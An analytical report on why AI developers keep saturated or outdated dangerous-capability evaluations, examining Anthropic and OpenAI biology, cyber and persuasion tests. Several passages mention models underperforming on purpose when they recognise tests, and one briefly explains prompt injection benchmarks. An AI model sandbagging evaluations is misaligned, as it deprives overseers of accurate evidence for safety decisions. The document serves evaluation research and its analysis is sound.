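# Outdated Dangerous-Capability Evaluations Kept for Comparability and Audit Continuity

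## How a dangerous-capability test goes out of date, and why it may be kept

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or carrying out AI research with little human help. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on tests and safeguards released with the model. Some are sets of questions about laboratory work. Others are hacking exercises on a simulated network, or sessions in which specialists try to plan an attack with the model and rate how much it helped. Many have a human baseline, which is the score of people who took the same test.

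The results have consequences because developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to them. A safety framework is a written policy that says which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a threshold is the level of capability at which the policy requires stronger ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes the core of these policies as if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

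### From a score to a decision

No test directly measures whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. Testers cannot observe this before release, so the company uses proxies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid discovery. It chose one test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on each, a score that serves as an early warning. GPT-5.4 Thinking met all three. OpenAI could not be certain that the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards.

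OpenAI concluded from its AI self-improvement results that GPT-5.4 Thinking was below the High threshold, which in this area means the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. One of the tests consists of 20 real research and engineering problems, each of which had delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best score of any model was 8.33%. Using a poor test result as evidence that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out.

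A test can rule out a danger only if the skill it measures is necessary for that danger. OpenAI describes excellent results on its three cyber tests as necessary but not sufficient for High capability. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic likewise calls its test of designing RNA sequences a "necessary but insufficient" indicator of the ability to design novel biological sequences. A model that lacks a necessary skill must be below the threshold, but a model that has it may be on either side, and other evidence is needed to tell which. The developer's own staff usually make that judgment. For the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached High in any tracked area.

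For some years this arrangement favoured release, because models did badly on most of the tests. In a January 2025 Transformer article, *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said developers were implicitly relying on low scores to argue that their models were safe. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the same article that such arguments would fail within a year, and to a fair extent they did. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several developers either received early warnings from their tests or could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution.

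### Three ways a test goes out of date

A test is saturated when recent models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Bengio and colleagues similarly call a benchmark saturated when many models' scores approach the top score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which the leading models (by default the top five) must have statistically similar scores that are also approaching the highest score the test appears to allow. Both conditions matter because five models stuck at 40% may have reached their own limit rather than the test's. These two kinds of limit are hard to tell apart in practice because reliable estimates of noise and of a test's ceiling are rare.

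Bengio and colleagues warn that many common capability evaluations are outdated, too narrow or affected by contamination (models having trained on the test questions). They report that leading models score over 90% on MMLU, which has undergraduate-level exam questions, and over 80% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey. Even among benchmarks younger than two years, the rate was 42.9%, compared with 54.5% among those older than five. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, though language models drafted most of that text and RAND's researchers checked it. All these figures describe AI testing in general,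 and the rate among dangerous-capability tests could be higher or lower.

Hacking tests are one example among dangerous capabilities. OpenAI used to report scores on high-school, collegiate and professional hacking puzzles, but as models improved it kept only the professional ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that by July 2026 frontier models had outgrown hacking benchmarks generally. METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete have also reached the end of their usable range.

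A test can stop being useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities well before models reach its maximum score. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a virology test on which experts scored about 22%. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, leaving plenty of room for improvement. But current frontier models no longer score below the experts, so the test can no longer support a claim that a model is safe.

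A test can also go out of date when elicitation improves. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and a score reflects the elicitation as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a model named s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when testers let it use more computing power on each answer. The questions had not changed, and the earlier scores were too low. OpenAI therefore presents its results as a lower bound, and says that additional prompting, further training and longer runs, among other things, could bring out more ability.

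People often dispute whether a developer has done enough here. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post, questions the budget in Anthropic's RNA design task, which gave people two to three hours and the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens of text. The reviewers' rough estimate, based mainly on comparing the price of the tokens ($50) with scientists' wages, is that the people received two to ten times more resources than the model. They agree with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the model but ask the company to show how the score changes as the budget grows.

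A changed threat model can make a test obsolete even when its scores are sound. A threat model is an account of who could cause harm with a model, by what steps, and where the model would help. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. One covers people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons, and the other covers a well-resourced team that wants a novel weapon and would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. The company already treats its strongest models as able to help the novices, so its remaining question is whether they can help the expert team, but its older virology tests were built for the novices. Developers expect such shifts. In a passage reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's earlier scaling policy states that the thresholds "represent our current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic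 risks". A worse problem is a threat model that was vague from the start. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that industry thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and that a developer that tests without accounting for experts may underestimate the risk.

The right fix depends on what is wrong with the test. Harder questions will fix a saturated test. If the problem is elicitation, the old questions may still work, but the testers need to run them again with better tools and a larger budget. If the threat model has changed, neither step helps, and the developer needs a different test.

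### Reasons for keeping an old one

Developers still report legacy tests, meaning earlier tests or versions that newer ones have replaced or joined, most obviously to track trends across models. Scores from different models or dates are comparable only if testers measured them in the same way, and a new test has no earlier scores to compare with. Anthropic applies its benchmarks of notable capability on the RNA task to the original scoring method "for consistency with prior system cards", although it has since found measures that separate recent models better. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, which covers a later Anthropic post about safety tests in general, quotes the company's admission that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on a set of tests that someone built. Changing the tests therefore removes the basis for that comparison.

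A developer that wants a new test without losing the old trend can try linking, which means running both versions on the same models so that scores on one can be translated into the other. This requires extra runs and continued access to the older models.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* argues that when developers compare each new model with earlier AI systems, rather than with people or non-AI tools, they can come to treat growing potential for harm as acceptable progress, because each increase looks small even though the total does not. This is a serious objection to relying on the trend, but it applies more to the choice of baseline than to old tests, since an old test with a human baseline provides the fixed comparison that critics want.

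Human baselines and the thresholds built on them are also probably expensive to replace, judging by the number of people involved. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has put 57 people through the RNA task since 2018. OpenAI recruited 19 PhD scientists for one set of questions about laboratory protocols and 12 for another, on which the 80th-percentile expert score of 36.4% became the indicative threshold. If a developer changes the questions or the scoring, it has to find the experts again or give up the comparison. Anthropic gives "parity with the way human performance was incentivized and evaluated" as a second reason for staying with the old RNA scores. The need for parity also conflicts with better elicitation. When Anthropic gave its models a 24-hour budget and eight graded reports from earlier attempts, it noted that the results were no longer directly comparable with the human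 ones.

An old test can also reveal an unexpected drop in scores. OpenAI uses a different kind of test, its estimates of how often a model produces forbidden content or deceives users, "primarily as a check for potentially concerning regressions". Extending this purpose to dangerous-capability tests is a reasonable inference. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of scenarios in OpenAI's simulated-network exercises and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 73.33%, a drop visible because both models took the same exercises. Such a drop may reflect a real loss of capability or just noise. The model may also have refused some tasks, which Anthropic saw on a small fraction of its biology tasks even in a version trained without safeguards, or underperformed on purpose, which Bengio and colleagues say researchers have observed in experiments. Easy tests suit this purpose rather well because a strong model should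 pass them.

Outsiders also need stable tests. An audit is an outside party's check of a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, and an auditor who wants to repeat a result needs the same questions, settings and scoring that the developer used. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends documenting test configurations so that others can reproduce the results, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reports from all the developers it compared were weak on examples of test material and on detailed lists of elicitation conditions. OpenAI deliberately keeps one of its biology sets unpublished so that the questions do not leak into training data. Keeping an old test therefore helps outsiders only if they can access it. Legal duties on developers, where they exist, add to the pressure for a stable record.

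The last reason is protection against the charge of changing the test to suit the result. Builders of ordinary benchmarks have stated this reason most clearly. The maintainer of *IBIB* (2026), a test of AI systems for business use, found that four of its seven parts had saturated but kept the original scores and weights, arguing that reweighting after seeing results would invalidate the frozen comparison. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting tests in high-stakes fields, proposes setting pass marks before the scores arrive, so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit a result. Outsiders have cause for suspicion when a test vanishes. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a developer may omit a benchmark for strategic, cost or positioning reasons unrelated to saturation, and outsiders cannot tell these reasons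 apart. The suspicion would be more serious for dangerous-capability tests, since the developer that picks the test also decides whether its own model needs more expensive safeguards.

Developers sometimes report an outdated test because they prefer to leave nothing out. Anthropic no longer trusts scores on a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening as a guide to real-world viability and intends to retire the test, but reported it once more "for completeness". In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its standard set of forbidden requests as relatively saturated and no longer useful for seeing incremental change, but still published the scores.

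### What a pass or a failure is worth

An assessor can use simple arithmetic to work out how much they can still learn from such a test. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Passing a dangerous-capability test means showing the dangerous ability, so a pass is the worrying result.

If 200 of 1,000 models are above a threshold, an assessor who knows nothing else about a model gives it a 20% chance of being above. On a good test, 90% of the models above the threshold and 10% of those below it pass. The models that fail are 20 from above and 720 from below, so a model that fails has a 2.7% chance (20 in 740) of being above. On a saturated test, 99% of the models above and 95% of those below pass, which is 198 and 760 models. A model that passes has a 20.7% chance (198 in 958) of being above, so the assessor learns almost nothing from a pass. Passing five such tests would raise the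 chance only to 23.5%, even if their errors were independent.

| Test | Pass rate of models above the threshold | Pass rate of models below it | Chance of being above after a pass | Chance of being above after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 69.2% | 2.7% |
| Saturated | 99% | 95% | 20.7% | 4.8% |
| Weakly elicited | 50% | 5% | 71.4% | 11.6% |

A failure on the saturated test, by contrast, lowers the chance that a model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 4.8%. An old test can still rule out a model that fails it, which is why *EvalSafetyGap* grants that a saturated benchmark may remain useful as a coarse filter. It will seldom catch anything, though, because only 42 of the 1,000 models fail, and a frontier developer's model is unlikely to be among them.

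The weakly elicited test is the good test run with poor prompts or too small a budget, so that only half of the models above the threshold pass. A model that fails now has an 11.6% chance of being above the threshold. An assessor who still believes the original pass rates will put that chance at 2.7%, underestimating it more than fourfold. Weak elicitation therefore misleads assessors towards release, whereas saturation leaves an attentive assessor's estimate roughly unchanged. A pass is still strong evidence, because the model showed the ability despite poor elicitation.

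The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model was about this difference between a pass and a failure. OpenAI judged the model to be on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so still below the High threshold. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that OpenAI itself described one of its four biology tests as reaching saturation, and that the model matched or beat the experts on the other three. None of those results is a failure, so none could rule out High capability, and the critic complains that OpenAI did not explain what other evidence did.

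## Anthropic's biology tests, old versions kept beside new ones

By September 2026 Anthropic was in much the same position as OpenAI had been with o3. Its model scored high on most of the biology tests, so few results could rule out a danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic calls the threat model about novices and known weapons CB-1, and the one about expert teams and novel weapons CB-2.

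For CB-1, Anthropic used three kinds of automated test that it had developed for earlier models. The first is a pair of long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, scores on these tasks ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 across models, so at least one older model had done better. The second is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, and the third tests whether a model can get DNA designs past safety screening. Several of the CB-1 scores come from an earlier snapshot without harmlessness training, because the finished model tended to refuse such tasks.

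Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also covered bioweapons knowledge questions, the public LAB-Bench questions, creative biology and short computational tasks, none of which is on the list for Mythos 5.1. The decision these tests informed is also largely settled. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold then in force and released it with stronger safeguards. It now treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it does not claim to be sure that they do.

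### The DNA synthesis screening test

Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built a test of whether a model can produce designs that would pass this screening and still work. A program grades the answers on five criteria for each of ten pathogens. A model reaches Anthropic's "low concern" level if it meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens with at least one method, and the "high concern" level if it does so with every method. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria once, for one pathogen.

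Anthropic cautions that on some criteria the grading program may reject approaches that could work, and that it may accept answers that would not produce a functioning virus. Every model in the comparison got full marks on the two criteria that concern making the DNA and evading the screening, so the models differ only on the other three, which concern biological function. Because the program may err in both directions, a score of one pathogen out of ten can't be treated as either a lower or an upper bound on a model's ability.

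The all-or-nothing rule for low concern makes such mistakes matter more. If the program wrongly rejected 5% of sound answers and graded one answer per pathogen (both assumptions are illustrative), a model that always answered correctly would pass on all ten pathogens about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If the program wrongly rejected 10%, the figure would be 35%. Allowing more attempts per pathogen would help a capable model pass, but it would also give a weak model more chances to pass by mistake.

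Anthropic reported the test for Opus 4 in 2025, kept it in a later card between the virology questions and LAB-Bench, and reported it again for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic writes that it had raised its concern about the test "in prior cards" and that the concern was growing, so at least two earlier cards contained both the test and the concern. Anthropic plans to retire the test but gave no date and named no replacement.

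Readers learned little from those extra rounds of reporting. *Section 2* reports that Mythos Preview could design sequences that assemble or sequences that evade screening, but could not reliably do both. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 similarly, as able to evade certain screening criteria but not to succeed reliably at the whole task. The scores do not show whether the models made no progress between the two cards or the grading failed to detect it. The result did not affect the decision either. Mythos 5.1 fell far short of low concern, but Anthropic still concluded from its CB-1 tests, taken together with the wider set, that the model may have crossed the threshold.

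The screening test is the only CB-1 test on the list that Mythos 5.1 did badly on, and without it every remaining score is above its benchmark. A developer that wanted its model to seem safe would have kept the test, so its retirement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's stated reason is the real one. Previous cards had also warned of the flaw, so Anthropic did not discover it after seeing an inconvenient score.

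Retiring the test ends a record that outsiders could follow from 2025. Anthropic could save part of it without new runs by repairing the grader and applying it to stored answers from older models, if it still has them. But every model already gets full marks on two of the five criteria, so even a repaired version would rely on the other three to distinguish models.

### Two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test

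SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic updated the code that runs the test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic judges that the updated version "maintains parity with the legacy implementation" and gives two models' scores on both versions. The table adds two scores from *Section 2* that predate the update.

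| Test-taker | Legacy version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.483 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.574 | not reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | not reported | 0.58 |
| Human experts (average) | 0.221 | 0.221 |

The two versions rank Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in opposite orders. Opus 5 is 0.03 ahead on the legacy version, and Mythos 5 is 0.04 ahead on the updated one. Anthropic says it does not consider these deviations "meaningful differences in CB-1 capabilities". This is a claim about danger, and the published numbers would not support a further claim that the two versions give the same score or ranking.

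The claim of parity holds easily for the decision about safeguards. The experts averaged 0.221, and every model in the table scored more than twice that. A change of 0.04 would still leave Opus 5 and Mythos 5 far above the expert score, so both versions put both models above the experts. The same is true of Opus 4.6, so this benchmark had stopped separating Anthropic's frontier models by February 2026 at the latest.

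The claim is weaker for trends. The improvement of 0.091 from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is more than twice the largest gap between test versions, so it probably reflects a real difference between the models. Differences among later models are too small to trust across versions. Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 is an improvement on Mythos 5's legacy score of 0.56 but a slight decline from its updated score of 0.59. Only the second comparison uses the same version of the test, and Anthropic could make it only because it had run Mythos 5 again.

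The reversal could be noise or an effect of the new settings. The average across the two models barely moved, from 0.575 to 0.57, so the update does not seem to have made the test easier or harder overall. But one model lost 0.04 and the other gained 0.03, so no single correction would convert legacy scores into updated ones. If the new settings suit Mythos 5 better than Opus 5, the difference is a real effect of elicitation and would recur in repeated runs. Running each version several times on each model would settle the question. Anthropic plots confidence intervals for its scores but gives none for the gaps between versions, and two models are very few for linking the two versions' scores.

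Scores on this test have also stopped rising. Mythos Preview and the three newer models all scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on whichever version Anthropic used. The test may be nearly saturated well below the maximum of 1.00 because of the questions themselves, for instance if some of the official answers are open to dispute. If so, a future model that is better at virology might not score any higher.

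Running a model on both versions of a question set like this one takes few resources, and the legacy score of Mythos 5.1 would also have been useful. The older models are a harder problem, because readers can place Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the new scale only to within several hundredths unless Anthropic also runs them on the updated version.

In another part of the card, on prompt injection, Anthropic instead gave up some historical comparison to get a fairer and larger test of current models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The company Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks that people devised in public competitions against particular models. Those models do worse on the benchmark than models that were not targeted, because the attacks fit them. Anthropic therefore stopped reporting some of its older models, which allowed it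 to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The benchmark measures robustness, not dangerous capability, but Anthropic faced the same choice between keeping old scores and improving the test.

### New measures on the RNA task, old thresholds

Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task concerns CB-2. A model receives RNA sequences with an experimental score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences, and then proposes new sequences that should score high. Until Mythos 5, Anthropic reported a prediction score and a design score. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks all the test sequences in the right order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one, and −1 if its order is exactly backwards. The design score is the measured function of the best sequence the model proposed.

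Anthropic's newer measures are the prediction score on only the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all the designs a model proposes. They separate recent models better, probably because the original measures miss what the strongest models do differently. A correlation over all sequences depends mostly on the many ordinary ones, while a designer needs to recognise the few excellent ones. The best design's score depends on a single success. If two models each propose 100 sequences, and 5 of the first model's and 60 of the second's are excellent, their best designs could score the same, but their medians would be far apart.

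The benchmarks still use the old measures. A model passes the lower one if its average over eight attempts is above the 75th percentile of Dyno's human participants, and the higher one if the average is above the best human. Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping the old measures, consistency with earlier cards and parity with how Dyno rewarded and graded the participants. Parity is the better reason. Participants who know that only their best design counts have a reason to submit risky ideas, most of which will fail, so their median will be poor. Judging them by the median afterwards would make the humans look weaker than they are and the models stronger. Anthropic's charts show human results only for the measures on which it has them.

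The drawback of keeping the old scores is that they have little room left to measure improvement. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview had already passed the lower benchmark and was the first model nearly to match leading experts. Mythos 5.1 passed that benchmark on both old scores and beat the 90th-percentile human on prediction. One of its attempts beat the best human, although Anthropic does not claim that its average did. Future models therefore have only one threshold left to pass on the old scores, which are worse than the new ones at telling strong models apart. A model could become much better at picking out the top sequences, the skill a designer of novel sequences needs most, without passing that threshold.

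The choice of measure changes which model looks strongest. Before Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 had the best result on the old prediction score, and Mythos 5 had the best on the new measure, the top 5%. Anthropic calls Opus 5 the previous best model on the task, but counts it among its weaker models and gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards. It had described its decision that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 therefore got stricter safeguards than Opus 5 and also did better on the new measure, although Anthropic's reasons for the safeguards were much broader than this one task.

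Anthropic defines no benchmarks for the new measures and uses them only for what it calls qualitative insights, so a jump in one of them triggers no specific response. It could keep the old benchmarks for the human comparison and add a benchmark on each of the new, better scores, measured against an earlier model. For example, it could announce before testing that a certain improvement over Mythos 5 in median design score would lead to more expert testing.

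In Anthropic's other CB-2 test from Dyno, a model predicts which modified shells of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies will assemble properly. The test has no human baseline. The benchmark is the score of ESM-2, a publicly available protein model, applied in a simple way. Dyno can repeat that comparison without recruiting anyone, and ESM-2 will not change. But beating ESM-2 shows less than beating experts, and Mythos 5.1 has already beaten it. The test was still useful for spotting a drop, since Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in two of the five conditions. Anthropic then read the models' reasoning, found that both had handled misleading data sensibly, and decided that the drop did not indicate lost ability.

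### Human judgment as the deciding evidence

Anthropic regards these automated scores as necessary but not sufficient for models of this class, so it relied on exercises in which people worked with the model to decide whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-2. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped. A 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet given any model that score. Some of the biologists had also evaluated Mythos 5, and they rated the new model as equal or lower. Having the same raters judge both models is a simple form of linking, and it makes the comparison more reliable than using two separate panels would. The sample is small, though, and one of three chemists gave the model a 0 while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable expert.

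The group exercises are harder to compare from one card to the next. For Mythos 5.1, five biologists, working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to complete a strategy against a crop disease, and seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Its card, as quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and on rare earths, in which 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said the same. The share rose from 78% to 81% and 88%, but the subject and the number of participants also changed, so the rise is weak evidence about the model.

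In the same commentary, thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complains that Anthropic does not say what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He expects a real jump in ability at some point and doubts that this method will catch it in advance. The complaint is fair, and it applies to Mythos 5.1 too. Anthropic has exact benchmarks for the automated tests, but those tests no longer settle the question. For the evidence that does, Anthropic describes weaknesses such as poor strategic judgment without saying how much improvement would be enough. The automated tests still offer a partly comparable record, because Anthropic reran two older models when it updated the virology test and left the RNA benchmarks on the old scores, but that record now matters less to the decision.

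### The saturated persuasion test

Another test in the card aged much faster than the biology ones. Anthropic's framework for legal compliance has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and exploit trust, and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing. To test this, Anthropic puts a version of the model without harmlessness training in a simulated social media environment, with one scenario on voter suppression and one on political polarisation. It runs each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty and reports the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

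Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 on voter suppression and 28.5 on polarisation, compared with previous bests of 24.0 for Mythos 5 and 26.0 for Opus 5. The new scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but it classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and Claude models had played the people the campaign was meant to influence. Anthropic had introduced this version of the test with Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, less than six weeks earlier.

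The saturation argument is the weaker of the two, because this test still separated recent models well, with voter suppression scores ranging from 18.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 29.5. A ceiling hides how far a model is above a threshold, but it does not by itself cast doubt on whether the model is above it. It would if models well below Tier 2 could also reach the top of the scale, but none of the other three models had reached it.

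The use of simulated people is a much better reason. Tier 2 depends partly on whether a person comes to trust the model and whether a change of belief lasts, and scores against Claude models cannot establish either. But a model that cannot run the campaign even in a simulation is unlikely to manage it in reality, so low scores could still have supported a rule-out. Mythos 5.1's high scores removed that possibility.

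Anthropic cannot say with full confidence that its models have CB-1 capabilities, but it applies the CB-1 safeguards anyway. For manipulation, by contrast, it left Tier 2 undecided and says it is strengthening its mitigations while it builds a more realistic test. It also notes that the fully trained versions refused both scenarios, which protects against ordinary users but not against someone who finds a way around the training.

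## Biology question sets and a laboratory trial

Like Anthropic, OpenAI applies biology safeguards without being sure that its models need them, and it rates its main models High as a precaution. It still publishes scores on four sets of biology questions from a time when a low score could show that a model was below High.

### What the questions ask

A model has High capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesises in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that laboratory skill is one of the main bottlenecks, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work. A beginner can find a published protocol, but when the experiment fails, they usually need an experienced colleague to spot the mistake. A model that can spot it might take the colleague's place. Watching beginners in a laboratory takes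 months, so OpenAI gives the model written accounts of laboratory problems and compares its answers with scientists'.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions. Each describes a widely published protocol with a serious error added and the bad result, and the model has to explain how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions on 52 protocols that PhD scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work, so the answers are not online. The tacit knowledge set, which OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions about what people learn only by trying a protocol or knowing others in the field. The virology questions come from SecureBio, whose Virology Capabilities Test Anthropic also uses.

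OpenAI gives each set an indicative threshold based on experts' scores. The threshold for the tacit knowledge set is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. For the other sets, it is the 80th-percentile expert score.

These questions are a sensible basis for ruling out dangerous capability, because a model that can't diagnose a failed experiment on paper is unlikely to coach a novice through a real one. High scores are weaker evidence of danger, because the expert who wrote the question has already noticed the problem, described it in technical language and left out the irrelevant details. A novice would have to do all of that before the model could help.

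### Scores from o1-preview to GPT-6

In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 models on 50 open-ended questions about tacit knowledge. The models did only slightly better than o1-preview, released earlier that year, but all of them beat the older GPT-4o by at least 11%. This question set is not among the current four.

In 2025, OpenAI rated o3 below its High capability threshold, although one of the company's biology tests was reaching saturation. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be as capable as possible at biological threat creation. It still did worse than o3, and this result contributed to the decision to release it. That reasoning depended on o3 having been correctly rated below High.

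The table shows the 2026 scores. For the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI published the score of its best new model on each set. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest, on every set except tacit knowledge, where the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest.

| Question set | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
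| Virology | 31% | 55.5% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (refusals counted as correct) | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The GPT-5.6 models scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench question sets. OpenAI thought the sets might be saturated and the drops might be noise. In September it said it was considering retiring both sets.

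Saturation is a more convincing explanation for the tacit knowledge set, where models match the experts' combined answers, than for TroubleshootingBench, where Astra still got half the questions wrong. A plateau at 48% could mean that many official answers are disputable, or that models have stopped improving at this skill. In either case, small differences between successive models mean little, because with 156 questions the sampling error on a score near 48% is about four points.

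Refusals also make the scores hard to interpret. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer to get a conservative upper bound, because safety training can hide ability. A model that refuses more questions therefore looks more capable, and OpenAI attributes most of Astra's large score increases to its higher refusal rate.

A later release allowed a check on how far the upper bound overstates ability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, has the same weights as Astra but refuses less. On the 60 tacit knowledge questions, Astra got 38 right and OpenAI credited it with 16 more for refusals, 54 in total. Rosalind-6 got 47 right and received credit for 4, 51 in total. It therefore answered about 12 more questions than Astra but got only 9 more right. Its score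 was between 78.3% and 85.0%, a range that includes the 80% threshold, whereas Astra's upper bound was 90%. Some of the gap may be random variation between runs.

The sets have changed in other ways under the same names. The virology set had 350 questions in July and 322 in September. In its March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI compared virology scores with an expert baseline of 22.1%, and it later adopted the stricter 31%. It also described the 54% on ProtocolQA as a consensus of experts in the March card, but as the 80th percentile in later cards. These changes don't affect which side of the threshold a model falls on, but anyone who plots the published numbers as one trend will be comparing slightly different tests. Test settings also affect scores. Infobae reports that OpenAI lowered Astra's score on World-Class Bio, a SecureBio test of niche biological knowledge, from 61.6% to 59.2%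 because SecureBio had let Astra, but not the models it was compared with, search the web.

All four question sets reappear in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still has a section of tests for High capability in biology. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that results at that level fell slightly. He is less worried about the scores than about the possibility that the models recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose.

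### What a precautionary rating changes

OpenAI reasoned that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, two of them on sets that may be saturated, and should therefore be treated as High as a precaution. Passing a saturated test is weak evidence of danger, so the main reasons for the High rating are the virology result and the lack of convincing evidence against High capability. Astra failed ProtocolQA. That failure would have ruled out High capability if helping a novice required the ability to fix published protocols, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think it does.

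Once the High safeguards apply, OpenAI no longer needs to rule out that level of capability. The safeguards would stay the same if scores on these sets rose, and probably also if they fell. The only evidence OpenAI says could change its conclusion is further studies of how much models help people in a real laboratory. The precaution reverses the burden of proof. A developer that relies on low scores must worry that poor elicitation has made them too low, but OpenAI loses nothing in safety if its scores are too high.

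The safeguards also block scientists with legitimate reasons to ask. GPT-Rosalind-6 is partly a response to this problem. It refused 9.4% of the tacit knowledge questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra.

The sets can still help classify smaller models, which might be below High, although GPT-5.6 Terra and the still smaller Luna were both rated High. They can also reveal an unexplained drop, as in GPT-6.2. But the exact capability score now matters less than whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best systems refused over 90%.

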